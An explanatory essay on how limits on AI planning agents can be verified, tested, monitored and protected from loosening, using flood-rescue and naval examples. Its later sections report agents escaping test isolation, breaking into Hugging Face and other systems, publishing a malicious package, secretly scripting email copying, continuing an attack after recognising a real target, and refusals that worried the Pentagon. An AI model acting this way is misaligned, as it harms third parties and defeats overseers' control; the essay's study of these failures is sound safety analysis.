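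Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because there is much less to model in a firewall's environment than in a river's, and because formal verification has worked there before. In DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, formally verified components resisted sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system, which controls which programs can communicate with each other. In a planning agent, a verified core could guarantee that the planner can contact the boats only through the checker. Of everything an architecture-level limit needs, this guarantee is probably what existing methods are best able to prove.

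It would still take a lot of work. Ammann acknowledges that the effort needed for a proof has risen steeply with the size of the system, and the programme is counting on AI to do most of the proving. Trust would then rest mainly on the specification and the assumptions, which people would have to audit carefully. She also notes that anyone who receives a proof needs to know that it applies to the system they are using.

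### A dozen boats, or 100,000 agents

Checking several boats together is much harder than checking one. If each boat can be in 10 different situations, a dozen boats can be in a trillion combinations. Engineers call this *state explosion*. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) cites several tools for checking groups of agents, including MCMAS, an open-source model checker. Such tools can often treat many similar combinations as one, which helps if the boats run simple programs but helps less if each one runs a language model.

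*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (DARPA Information Processing Techniques Office, 2026) invited proposals for far larger groups of agents that organise themselves without a central planner. The groups would have 500 agents in the first phase, 5,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. Even if each agent had only two possible states, a group of 500 would have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

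The call does ask teams to guarantee that each agent will keep to its assigned role for up to 10,000 steps of reasoning while others feed it misleading information. The guarantees can be either statistical or *invariants*, which are properties that always hold. Teams that use formal analysis to coordinate the agents must explain how it will scale to more complex missions. But the main evaluations are simulated contests, first against a centrally controlled system and later between the teams, which a team could presumably win without a formal proof.

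A guarantee that each agent is unlikely to fail doesn't rule out failures in a large group. If every agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of abandoning its role during a mission, an average of ten agents in a group of 100,000 will do so. DARPA therefore also wants groups that can detect and isolate such agents. It will test this by instructing some agents to misbehave. This is a reasonable start, but an agent that misbehaves without instruction may be harder to spot.

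### Does Rice's theorem rule out proof?

Some people doubt that proofs about AI are possible even in principle. Their strongest mathematical support is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide for *every* program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does.

Suppose an inspector program could determine whether any given program will ever order an overloaded boat to leave. For any program *P* that has nothing to do with boats, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, sends the forbidden order. By checking whether the new program ever sends the order, the inspector could determine whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that in general.

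The theorem rules out an inspector that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular one. A checker that compares a passenger count with the number eight is easy to verify. Engineers can also reject any program that doesn't come with a proof of safety. They will reject some safe programs that way, but if the proofs are sound they won't accept a dangerous one. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) similarly recommends putting a system's main decisions in symbolic components, such as belief-desire-intention agents, and designing them for verification from the start. Dennis and colleagues' grid also avoids the theorem, because it has a finite number of states and a model checker can in principle visit them all.

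Rice's theorem is a problem when an agent does write and run its own programs, because no gate can reliably predict what every such program will do. The engineers would do better to control what the programs can reach, as with read-only access in the clinical-trial test.

### How much can a language model compute?

Vishal Sikka's complexity argument, which Defense One raised against the Pentagon's Agent Network, appears in full in a paper he wrote with Varin Sikka of Stanford. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from the amount of work a language model does. For an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, it performs roughly

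*N*²*d*

operations, however hard the question is. They measured a small Llama model on inputs of 17 tokens. It always used about 109 billion operations, whether the input asked about renewable energy or set an algebra problem. If a task needs more operations than the model performs, they argue, the model can't do it correctly except by luck. They conclude that language-model agents can't in general check each other's work either, because checking an answer can be as hard as finding it.

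This seems right as a limit on one pass through a model. But a model makes another pass for every token it writes, and it can use what it has already written as working notes. A laptop's processor also does a limited amount of work in each cycle, yet it can do long calculations over many cycles. The Sikkas doubt that longer reasoning solves the problem, partly because each pass still has the same limit, but that is also true of each processor cycle. Their better reason is that some tasks need far more tokens than any model gets. They cite work by researchers at Apple, in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of a puzzle whose solution grows exponentially. Exponential tasks eventually become too large for ordinary computers too, though usually at much larger sizes.

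Some of the Sikkas' examples are also weaker than they look. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the usual method takes *n*³ multiplications. But a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2*n*² tokens, which gives the model at least 4*n*⁴*d* operations, more than the task needs. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. The Sikkas count about 10¹⁷ possible routes to compare, but a textbook method, dynamic programming, gets the exact answer in about 400 million steps. A model with enough operations may still make mistakes, but their theorem doesn't show that it must.

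External tools address more of the argument, since an agent can leave hard calculations to ordinary software, and the Sikkas accept that combined systems can do more than a single model. But the agent still has to give that software the right inputs, and many of the agents that read satellite images made mistakes at that step.

Their claim about checking holds for some questions but not others. A checker may have to consider a huge number of alternatives to confirm that a plan is the best one, but it only has to read the plan once to confirm that no trip carries more than eight people. Compliance with a no-strike list or a spending limit is just as easy to check. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm test is harder, as is any rule that lets an agent cause harm only if no better plan exists. The argument is therefore a good reason to choose limits that are easy to check.

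Impossibility results like these also don't show how often an agent will fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes inevitability from frequency in its title. A model may be certain to fail on some input that nobody ever gives it. Finding out how often an agent fails on the inputs it does get requires testing.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

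Suppose testers put the flood agent through *n* independent simulated floods, and it never breaks the rule on rated loads. If it has a chance *p* of breaking the rule in each flood, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

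The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Highest breach rate that testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If each simulated flood lasts ten hours, running 30,000 of them one after another at normal speed would take 34 years. A hundred computers, each running the simulation at ten times normal speed, could finish in less than two weeks. So this much testing is realistic in simulation, but not with real boats.

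After one breach, the testers would need considerably more trials to support the same bound, about 47,000 with no further breaches. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero after any repair to the software or update to the language model inside the planner, because the earlier trials tested different software.

It is easy to claim too much from a clean record. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, that record supports only an upper bound of about three failures per million miles, at 95% confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues say the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of the same clean record.

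Small risks also add up within a plan. If each step complies with the rules 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, a plan of twenty steps complies with probability

0.999²⁰ = 98.0%

About one plan in fifty would then contain a breach. To bring that down to one plan in 10,000, each step could fail only about once in 200,000 times.

Engineers can sometimes combine test results to support a much lower failure rate. Suppose a load sensor and a camera each miss an overloaded boat once in 1,000 times, and the checker stops the boat if either detects the overload. If the two fail independently, both will miss it once in a million times. About 3,000 clean trials of each device would support the 1-in-1,000 figure, but testing the pair directly would take three million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this kind of calculation as a standard part of safety engineering.

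### When the sums mislead

All these calculations assume that the two devices fail independently, which is hard to achieve in a flood. The storm that covers the hull in mud and disrupts the load sensor also puts rain on the camera lens. If both devices tend to fail in the same storms, the true rate could be much closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 1 million.

Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the testers write 100 flood scenarios and run each one 300 times, for a total of 30,000 runs. If the agent does nearly the same thing each time it runs the same scenario, the runs provide little more evidence than 100 trials would, and the bound is about 3%, not 1 in 10,000.

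If each step of a 20-step plan has a 0.1% risk of breaking a limit, the risk for the whole plan can't exceed 2%, however the steps are connected. Compliance is therefore at least 98%, as long as the figure for each step is right. It may be wrong if testers measured steps separately, because an agent at step 15 relies on the results of the 14 before it. If an early mistake about the number of people on a roof lowers compliance to 99% for each of the last ten steps, compliance for the whole plan falls to about 90%.

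A low average failure rate can become irrelevant when an opponent chooses the inputs. The strait agent may break its rules on only one input in 10,000, but a rival navy that discovers that input can send it every night. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. Even without an opponent, 30,000 trials without a violation support the bound only for floods like the ones in the simulator.

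## Do the limits survive conditions their designers did not foresee?

Suppose a governor is designed to block any strike near a hospital, and engineers have proved that its logic is correct. In clear air, its camera recognises 99% of hospitals, so it misses 10 in every 1,000. In smoke, it recognises only 90% and misses 100. The proof is still valid because the logic hasn't changed, but the governor now fails to protect ten times as many hospitals.

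The same can happen to any limit that depends on information about the world. Weather can degrade a sensor, a situation can arise that no rule covers, or an opponent can change the conditions on purpose. The planner itself may also have learned a goal in training that differs from the one its designers intended.

### Fog and bad maps

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured how a camera system's ability to detect drones declines as fog thickens. They added ten levels of artificial fog to 91 clear-weather videos and ran the same detector on every version. They scored it on how many drones it found, how many of its detections were right and how accurately it outlined them. The combined score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, with most of the drop in light to moderate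 fog. A second detector, trained partly on foggy images, did better at every fog level but lost 9.1% of its accuracy in clear air, and it also failed in the thickest fog.

The 96% may be too high, because the artificial fog was thickest in the middle of the picture, where the camera operators had kept the drones. But *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic fog that thickens with distance, and also found a steep fall. In one of the worst-affected videos, a system trained on clear images scored 1.00 for tracking accuracy in clear air, 0.27 in moderate fog and 0.00 in the thickest fog. When half its training images were foggy, it scored 0.99 in moderate fog and 0.57 in the thickest.

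Pouladi and colleagues also found that fog causes many more missed drones than false alarms. If the same is true of hospitals, misses are the worse kind of error for a governor like Arkin's, which applies a prohibition only when the software has established that a protected site is nearby. If the software misses a hospital, the governor proceeds as if none were there. A stored map would help with hospitals, though not with ambulances. Designers could also reverse the default, so that the weapon fires only when its camera could detect a hospital if one were there. It would then seldom fire in fog, which is tolerable for most weapons.

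Disaster teams have met this kind of problem in real use. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) describes software used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene that graded the damage to 415 buildings from drone photographs in 18 minutes. But the map data didn't line up with the photographs, which cut the software's performance by at least 39.1% until people corrected the alignment by hand. The finest photographs also showed about 15 times as much detail per centimetre as the coarsest. Emergency services will rarely change a rescue to get the images a model works best with. *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025) explains that the agencies in charge had sent the Florida drones out for their own purposes, not to suit the software.

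### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark traffic lights and programmed the cars to treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. With lights out across the city, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

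The rule for one dark traffic light was adequate, and the failure came from applying it everywhere at once. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. A flood agent with a rule for one boat that loses its engine could have the same trouble if debris disabled six boats in one narrow street.

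### An opponent who chooses the input

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious software package on a public registry during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from this registry as safe to install. The package's hidden code ran, and the model obtained the company's credentials.

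The model hadn't targeted that company and had no information that it existed, so this is only a rough stand-in for a deliberate attack on a safety check. Still, the scanner was a checker built to handle hostile packages, and it failed because it accepted its inputs without verifying them at one step. A deliberate opponent would look for that step. In the strait, a rival navy could learn which patterns of speed and radio silence set off the agent's alerts, then have fishing boats produce them every night.

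### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an AI system learns a goal that looks right during training but turns out to be wrong in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, but in every training level, running to the end had earned the same points as collecting the coin.

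Varied training helps less than one might expect. Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end still earns 99.9% of the possible reward, and a training method that stops when the average is close to perfect will leave it alone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative, which judges the agent by its worst level. If *V*(*π*, *θ*) is what agent *π* earns on level *θ*, and *V*\*(*θ*) is the most that any agent could earn there, training looks for the agent with the smallest value of

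max over *θ* of [*V*\*(*θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*)]

The agent that runs to the end loses everything on the unusual level, so training on the worst case penalizes that mistake. In simple grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Methods based on the worst case were more robust, but they didn't always find the best agent. They also cover only the levels that the trainers' software can produce.

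Nobody can yet reliably predict which goal a given course of training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem by testing agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. Even training meant to make a model safer may have side effects. On 18 November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training to resist *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads.

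Architecture-level limits work better against this kind of change than against the others. Suppose every survivor in the flood agent's training simulations had a torch, and the agent learned to go to lights instead of people. It would send boats to street lamps, but a working gate would still stop overloaded boats from leaving. The protection is weaker if the gate is also a trained model, because it may have learned the wrong goal too.

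### When most alarms are false

The strait agent checks its sensors for signs of an attack and raises the alert level if it finds them. Suppose a real attack is under way in one check per million, the agent never misses one, and it gives a false alarm in one check per 10,000. A million checks then produce one real alarm and about 100 false ones. If *r* is the rate of real attacks and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is about

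*r* / (*r* + *f*)

which here is 1%. If unusual weather or a new kind of fishing boat raises the false-alarm rate to one per 1,000, the share drops to about 0.1%. The agent is still right in 99.9% of its checks.

With one check a minute, that is the difference between a false alarm every week and one every 17 hours. Each false alarm puts a nearby base on alert, which the other side can see. The watch officer also learns that dismissing the alarm is nearly always correct. A rival planning a real attack would want the officer to get used to dismissing alarms, and the fishing boats could cause that.

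If the agent also required confirmation from a second, equally good sensor, and the two failed independently, false alarms would fall to one in 100 million checks and about 99% of alarms would be real. But the failures may not be independent, because one storm may cause errors in both sensors, as with the flood boat's load sensor and camera.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and that tension was high. RFE/RL reports that Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command. He had about ten minutes, and judged the alarm false.

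Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the 1983 missile warning false. The main one was that a real American attack would have been a barrage meant to cripple the Soviet Union, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

Engineers could have programmed the radar comparison, since it only adds a second sensor. The argument about the barrage is different because the system was built to detect launches, while Petrov was asking whether these launches made sense as a plan. To use invented figures, suppose the odds that an alarm was real were 1 to 100. If only one real attack in 50 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds fall to 1 to 2,500. Designers can add this reasoning once somebody has thought of it. Petrov thought of it during the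 alarm, and a person can contribute such reasoning when a case falls outside the system's model.

Petrov's case alone can't show that people generally do this well. It is famous because he was right, and an officer who reasoned the same way during a small but real strike would have been disastrously wrong. According to Russia Matters, Petrov spent most of his time refining the warning system's software, so he knew its weaknesses better than most people who might have been on shift. Nor does anyone know what his superiors would have done with the warning. A navy can't assume that its watch officer will judge as well as Petrov did, though it could train officers on the ways the agent has failed before.

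### The tests of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their hacking tests had acted on real systems. The developers' usual safeguards were reduced or off because the testers wanted to see what the models could do. In each case, someone had relied on an assumption about where the agents could go or what they would do there.

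| Tester | Assumption that failed | What the agents did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents couldn't reach the internet or each other | Broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and a security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to its cause |
| Anthropic | The test environment was sealed | Gained access to three organisations' systems | A review of old test records |
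| AISI | Agents would use the open internet only to fetch tools | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to slip malicious code into public software | General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic |

OpenAI's case is the strongest evidence against architecture-level limits, because the agents escaped an isolation that was built into the architecture. They had to fetch software through a shared internal service, and they found flaws in it that gave them a way out and a place to leave each other messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one team noticed an agent using the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know the extent of the problem. They repaired the service and resumed the tests, and the agents found another way through.

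The difficulty of the tests seems to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI also believes that their unauthorised cooperation grew out of training models to work in teams, which would make it another case of a learned habit spreading to situations where nobody wanted it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several warnings. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research can't settle how avoidable the incident was, because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

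Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected. Anthropic found the problem in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it wasn't, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. The newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That is fair for the early part of each run, but hard to accept for Opus 4.7 after it recognised that its target was real.

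The same testing company's mistake had also let OpenAI's models onto the internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).

AISI had left internet access open on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision soon enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the connection. The unsanctioned actions came from 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, or about one in five, but this isn't a stable rate because most of the actions were part of a single long effort by one agent. The maintainer of the public software refused the malicious code. AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

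These were strong models that testers had asked to hack, and a flood agent would have no reason to attack anyone's computers. But any operator could make AISI's mistake of judging a safeguard adequate for one generation of planner and keeping it for the next. Replacing the planner changes the conditions, even if the river, the boats and the rules stay the same. A navy in the strait could also easily repeat Anthropic's mistake. If it uses the same agent for exercises and real watches, one wrong setting is enough for the agent to treat a real patrol boat as part of a drill.

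### Noticing the unfamiliar

The most direct remedy is a monitor that compares each input with the data used to build the system and flags inputs that differ too much. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) can be used to test such monitors. It includes six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather; a detector trained on each set; and mixed-weather tests of rules meant to catch the detectors' errors.

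A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can work perfectly and still leave the agent useless. If it flags 2% of images on an ordinary night but 90% on the night of a flood, and the agent stops at every flag, the agent will be idle for most of the night it was bought for. Some stops may also be unnecessary, since a detector trained on fog may cope with fog unlike any in its training data. And the monitor can miss wrong inputs that look familiar. If mud makes the load sensor read 500 kilograms when the true load is 700, the monitor won't flag the reading, because 500 kilograms is an ordinary load.

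### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a margin of error around a prediction and, on one condition, guarantees how often the truth will fall inside it. Suppose engineers load a boat 99 times in harbour with people of known weight, and record how far the true load exceeded the sensor's reading each time. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, which is 40 kilograms. From then on the checker adds 40 kilograms to every reading. If the next trip is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that the true load is no higher than the adjusted figure. In general, with *n* trials and an acceptable miss rate *α*, the engineers take the error in position

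(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

This method needs no theory of how the sensor works, which makes it attractive for systems that nobody fully understands. It does require *exchangeability*, meaning that the old cases and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. A muddy hull at night is not exchangeable with a clean one in harbour. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that violations of this condition are "all too common" and can produce misleading margins.

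The guarantee can also fail when the sensor behaves as it always did. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of cases is enough. Suppose 90% of harbour trips carry adults, for whom the margin holds 95% of the time, and 10% carry families with luggage, for whom it holds 45% of the time. Across all trips, the margin holds 90% of the time, as promised. If half the trips in the flood carry families, it holds 70% of the time.

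If engineers can put a limit on how much conditions will change, they can say how much of the guarantee survives. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a formula for a robot's safety monitor. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. A promised miss rate of *ε* then becomes at most

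*ε* + (*n* / (*n* + 1))(2*d* − *d*²)

With 99 trials, a promised miss rate of 10% can rise to 29% if *d* is 0.1 and to 84% if *d* is 0.5. Results are often better than this worst case. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics and tested it on other material, including much harder questions. The margins held more often than the theory required, but the theory requires little when the change is large. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested such guarantees with less encouraging results. In one case study, the margins held 92% of the time under familiar conditions, but across the paper's tests they missed the 90% target in nearly all settings. Even the familiar data varied more than a "robust" version of the method allowed.

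A planning agent adds a complication because it responds to the safety margins. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing the margins changes how the agents behave, and therefore the data used to set the margins. Once the checker adds 40 kilograms to each reading, the planner will start choosing different groups of passengers.

Recalibrating on the spot would deal with much of this. The method based on optimal transport can use readings from the new conditions without the true answers, so nobody would have to weigh passengers on a roof. It would still need to collect enough readings, and in a flood most lives may be at stake in the first hour.

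### Stopping, or asking for help

Designers can instead declare the conditions in which an agent may work, and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. As the blackout continued, Waymo had its taxis pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. After the blackout, the company announced an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, which in effect widens the conditions they can handle.

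A declared condition has to be something the agent can measure. "Visibility above 200 metres" is better than "no fog", because the detectors in the fog study lost most of their reliability within a narrow range of visibility. But the list of conditions can include only what its writers thought of, so it will omit an embankment that nobody considered. Withdrawal can also cause harm. If the flood agent withdraws the boats, people are left on roofs, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

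A gentler course is to reduce the agent's autonomy and have it ask a person before it acts. Waymo's cars did this, and their requests overwhelmed the staff. A crisis has the same effect because it gives every unit the same reason to ask for help at once. Suppose the emergency centre has contact with the flood agent for five minutes in each hour, and a person needs one minute to judge each request. If a dozen boats each ask twice an hour, the person can answer 5 of the 24 requests. For the other 19, the boats take the fallback action the designers chose. The strait agent can ask much more freely, at least until a rise in false alarms brings the watch officer ten times as many questions.

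The flood agent would do better to tighten its limits when readings look unfamiliar than to stop or wait for an answer. A boat rated for eight could carry six until somebody has checked the sensor. Moving 48 people would then take eight trips instead of six, and at 20 minutes a trip the last group would wait 40 minutes longer. The service would have to choose the margin before the flood, and a margin of two people would protect only against errors of about that size, such as a sensor that reads 150 kilograms too low. It would not protect against a sensor that mud has jammed at a single reading.

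## Who can loosen the limits, and can light human supervision make up for their gaps?

An emergency service that can lower its boats' limit from eight passengers to six can also raise it to twelve. The limit binds the planner because every order to a boat has to pass through the checker, but the service owns the checker and can edit its rules. The navy in the strait could loosen its limit with a much smaller edit. Its engineers wrote that the agent must never use the drone, the radar and the raised alert against the same ship at once. If an officer changes "at once" to "within the same minute", the rule remains, but the agent can take all three steps in three minutes.

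A limit that nobody could change would be a hazard, because somebody has to be able to correct faulty rules, such as the published code that ranked an aircraft's ethical violations in reverse. The important questions are who can change a limit and whether anyone else finds out.

### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how much work it takes to turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. They put two humanoid robots in a small arena with a right button and a wrong one. One robot played a person who didn't know which was which. The other had this information and an "ethical layer" similar to Winfield's consequence engine. About once a second, this layer worked out which button the "person" was heading for. It then predicted and scored the results of five possible actions (going to either button, pointing at either button, or doing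 nothing). If the scores differed enough, it made the robot take the highest-scoring action.

The score depended on how far somebody would end up from the wrong button. If that distance is *d* metres, the score is

1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

which is about 0.08 for somebody standing on the wrong button and over 0.99 for somebody a metre away from it. The only difference between the three versions of the robot was one line of code, which determined whose score counted.

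| Version | What it maximises | When the "person" heads for the wrong button | When the "person" heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Waves and points to the right one | Does not interfere |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The person's score with a minus sign | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one |

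The aggressive robot gains nothing by misleading the person. It uses the same predictions as the ethical robot, including the prediction that people follow its advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone can exploit the AI in an ethical robot to make an unethical one. Their demonstration is convincing for robots like theirs, which have to model what people want and how they will react, but less so for a simple gate. A checker that compares a boat's load with a number has no model of people, so deleting it leaves the passengers unprotected but doesn't make the boat able to deceive them. A governor can choose a sensible fallback action only if it can estimate the danger to people, but the more information it has about them, the more damage someone can do by changing a line of its code.

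### Locks, signatures and auditors

As a technical safeguard, Vanderelst and Winfield consider making a robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling it if the check fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. It would also suit the flood agent poorly, since boats that lose contact with the server would stop working just when people need them.

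A digital signature works without a connection. The body that approves the rules uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text. The checker holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one, and loads only rules whose signature matches. Changing a single character of the rules makes the signature invalid. This protects well against an intruder or a careless technician, but if the navy holds the secret key, it can sign any rules it likes.

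The key can be split so that a change needs signatures from two of three bodies, say the emergency service, the manufacturer and a regulator. No single body could then loosen the limits. But if a rule turns out to be wrong during a flood, the service may not reach a second signatory in time, so two of the three would have to sign emergency rules beforehand, such as the limit of eleven for a collapsing building. A split key also can't stop the owner, or anyone else who has the boat in a workshop, from fitting a different computer and so replacing the checker along with its rules.

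Outside auditors could discover that. They can compare the installed software with the approved version and look through the agent's records for actions the rules should have blocked. How much this deters depends on the frequency of visits. If a navy loosens its limits on 3 days out of 30 and an auditor arrives on one random day each month, a single visit has a 10% chance of catching it. Twelve visits have a chance of

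1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

A record that the owner can't rewrite would work much better than visits from auditors. But auditors find a change only after it has happened, and a military can refuse to admit them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering can't prevent misuse and that preventing it requires law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also, in effect, block the loosening of limits by refusing to sell a system without them. Anthropic tried something like this with the Pentagon in 2026.

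Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed.

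In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally barred the company's products from his department's supply chain under two laws, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts, with opposite results.

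In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She saw no basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

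The majority relied on evidence about reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

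Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive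 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). There is no public sign of a decision yet.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. A commander needs to know before an operation what a system will refuse to do, and Claude's refusals are hard to predict because they come partly from training. The department can also argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight. Anthropic argues that the models aren't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without labeling the supplier a security risk.

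The worry about surprise refusals supports putting limits in the architecture, because a gate with published rules blocks the same actions in exercises as in battle, and a commander can plan for that. It wouldn't settle the dispute, though, because the department also objected to the supplier having the final say. A limit that the customer can remove offers no protection against that customer, but the appeals court's reasoning suggests that a limit the customer can't remove may be grounds for excluding the supplier. The Pentagon has also begun removing Claude from its systems, and one company's restriction doesn't bind a buyer that can go to another supplier.

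### What Directive 3000.09 requires

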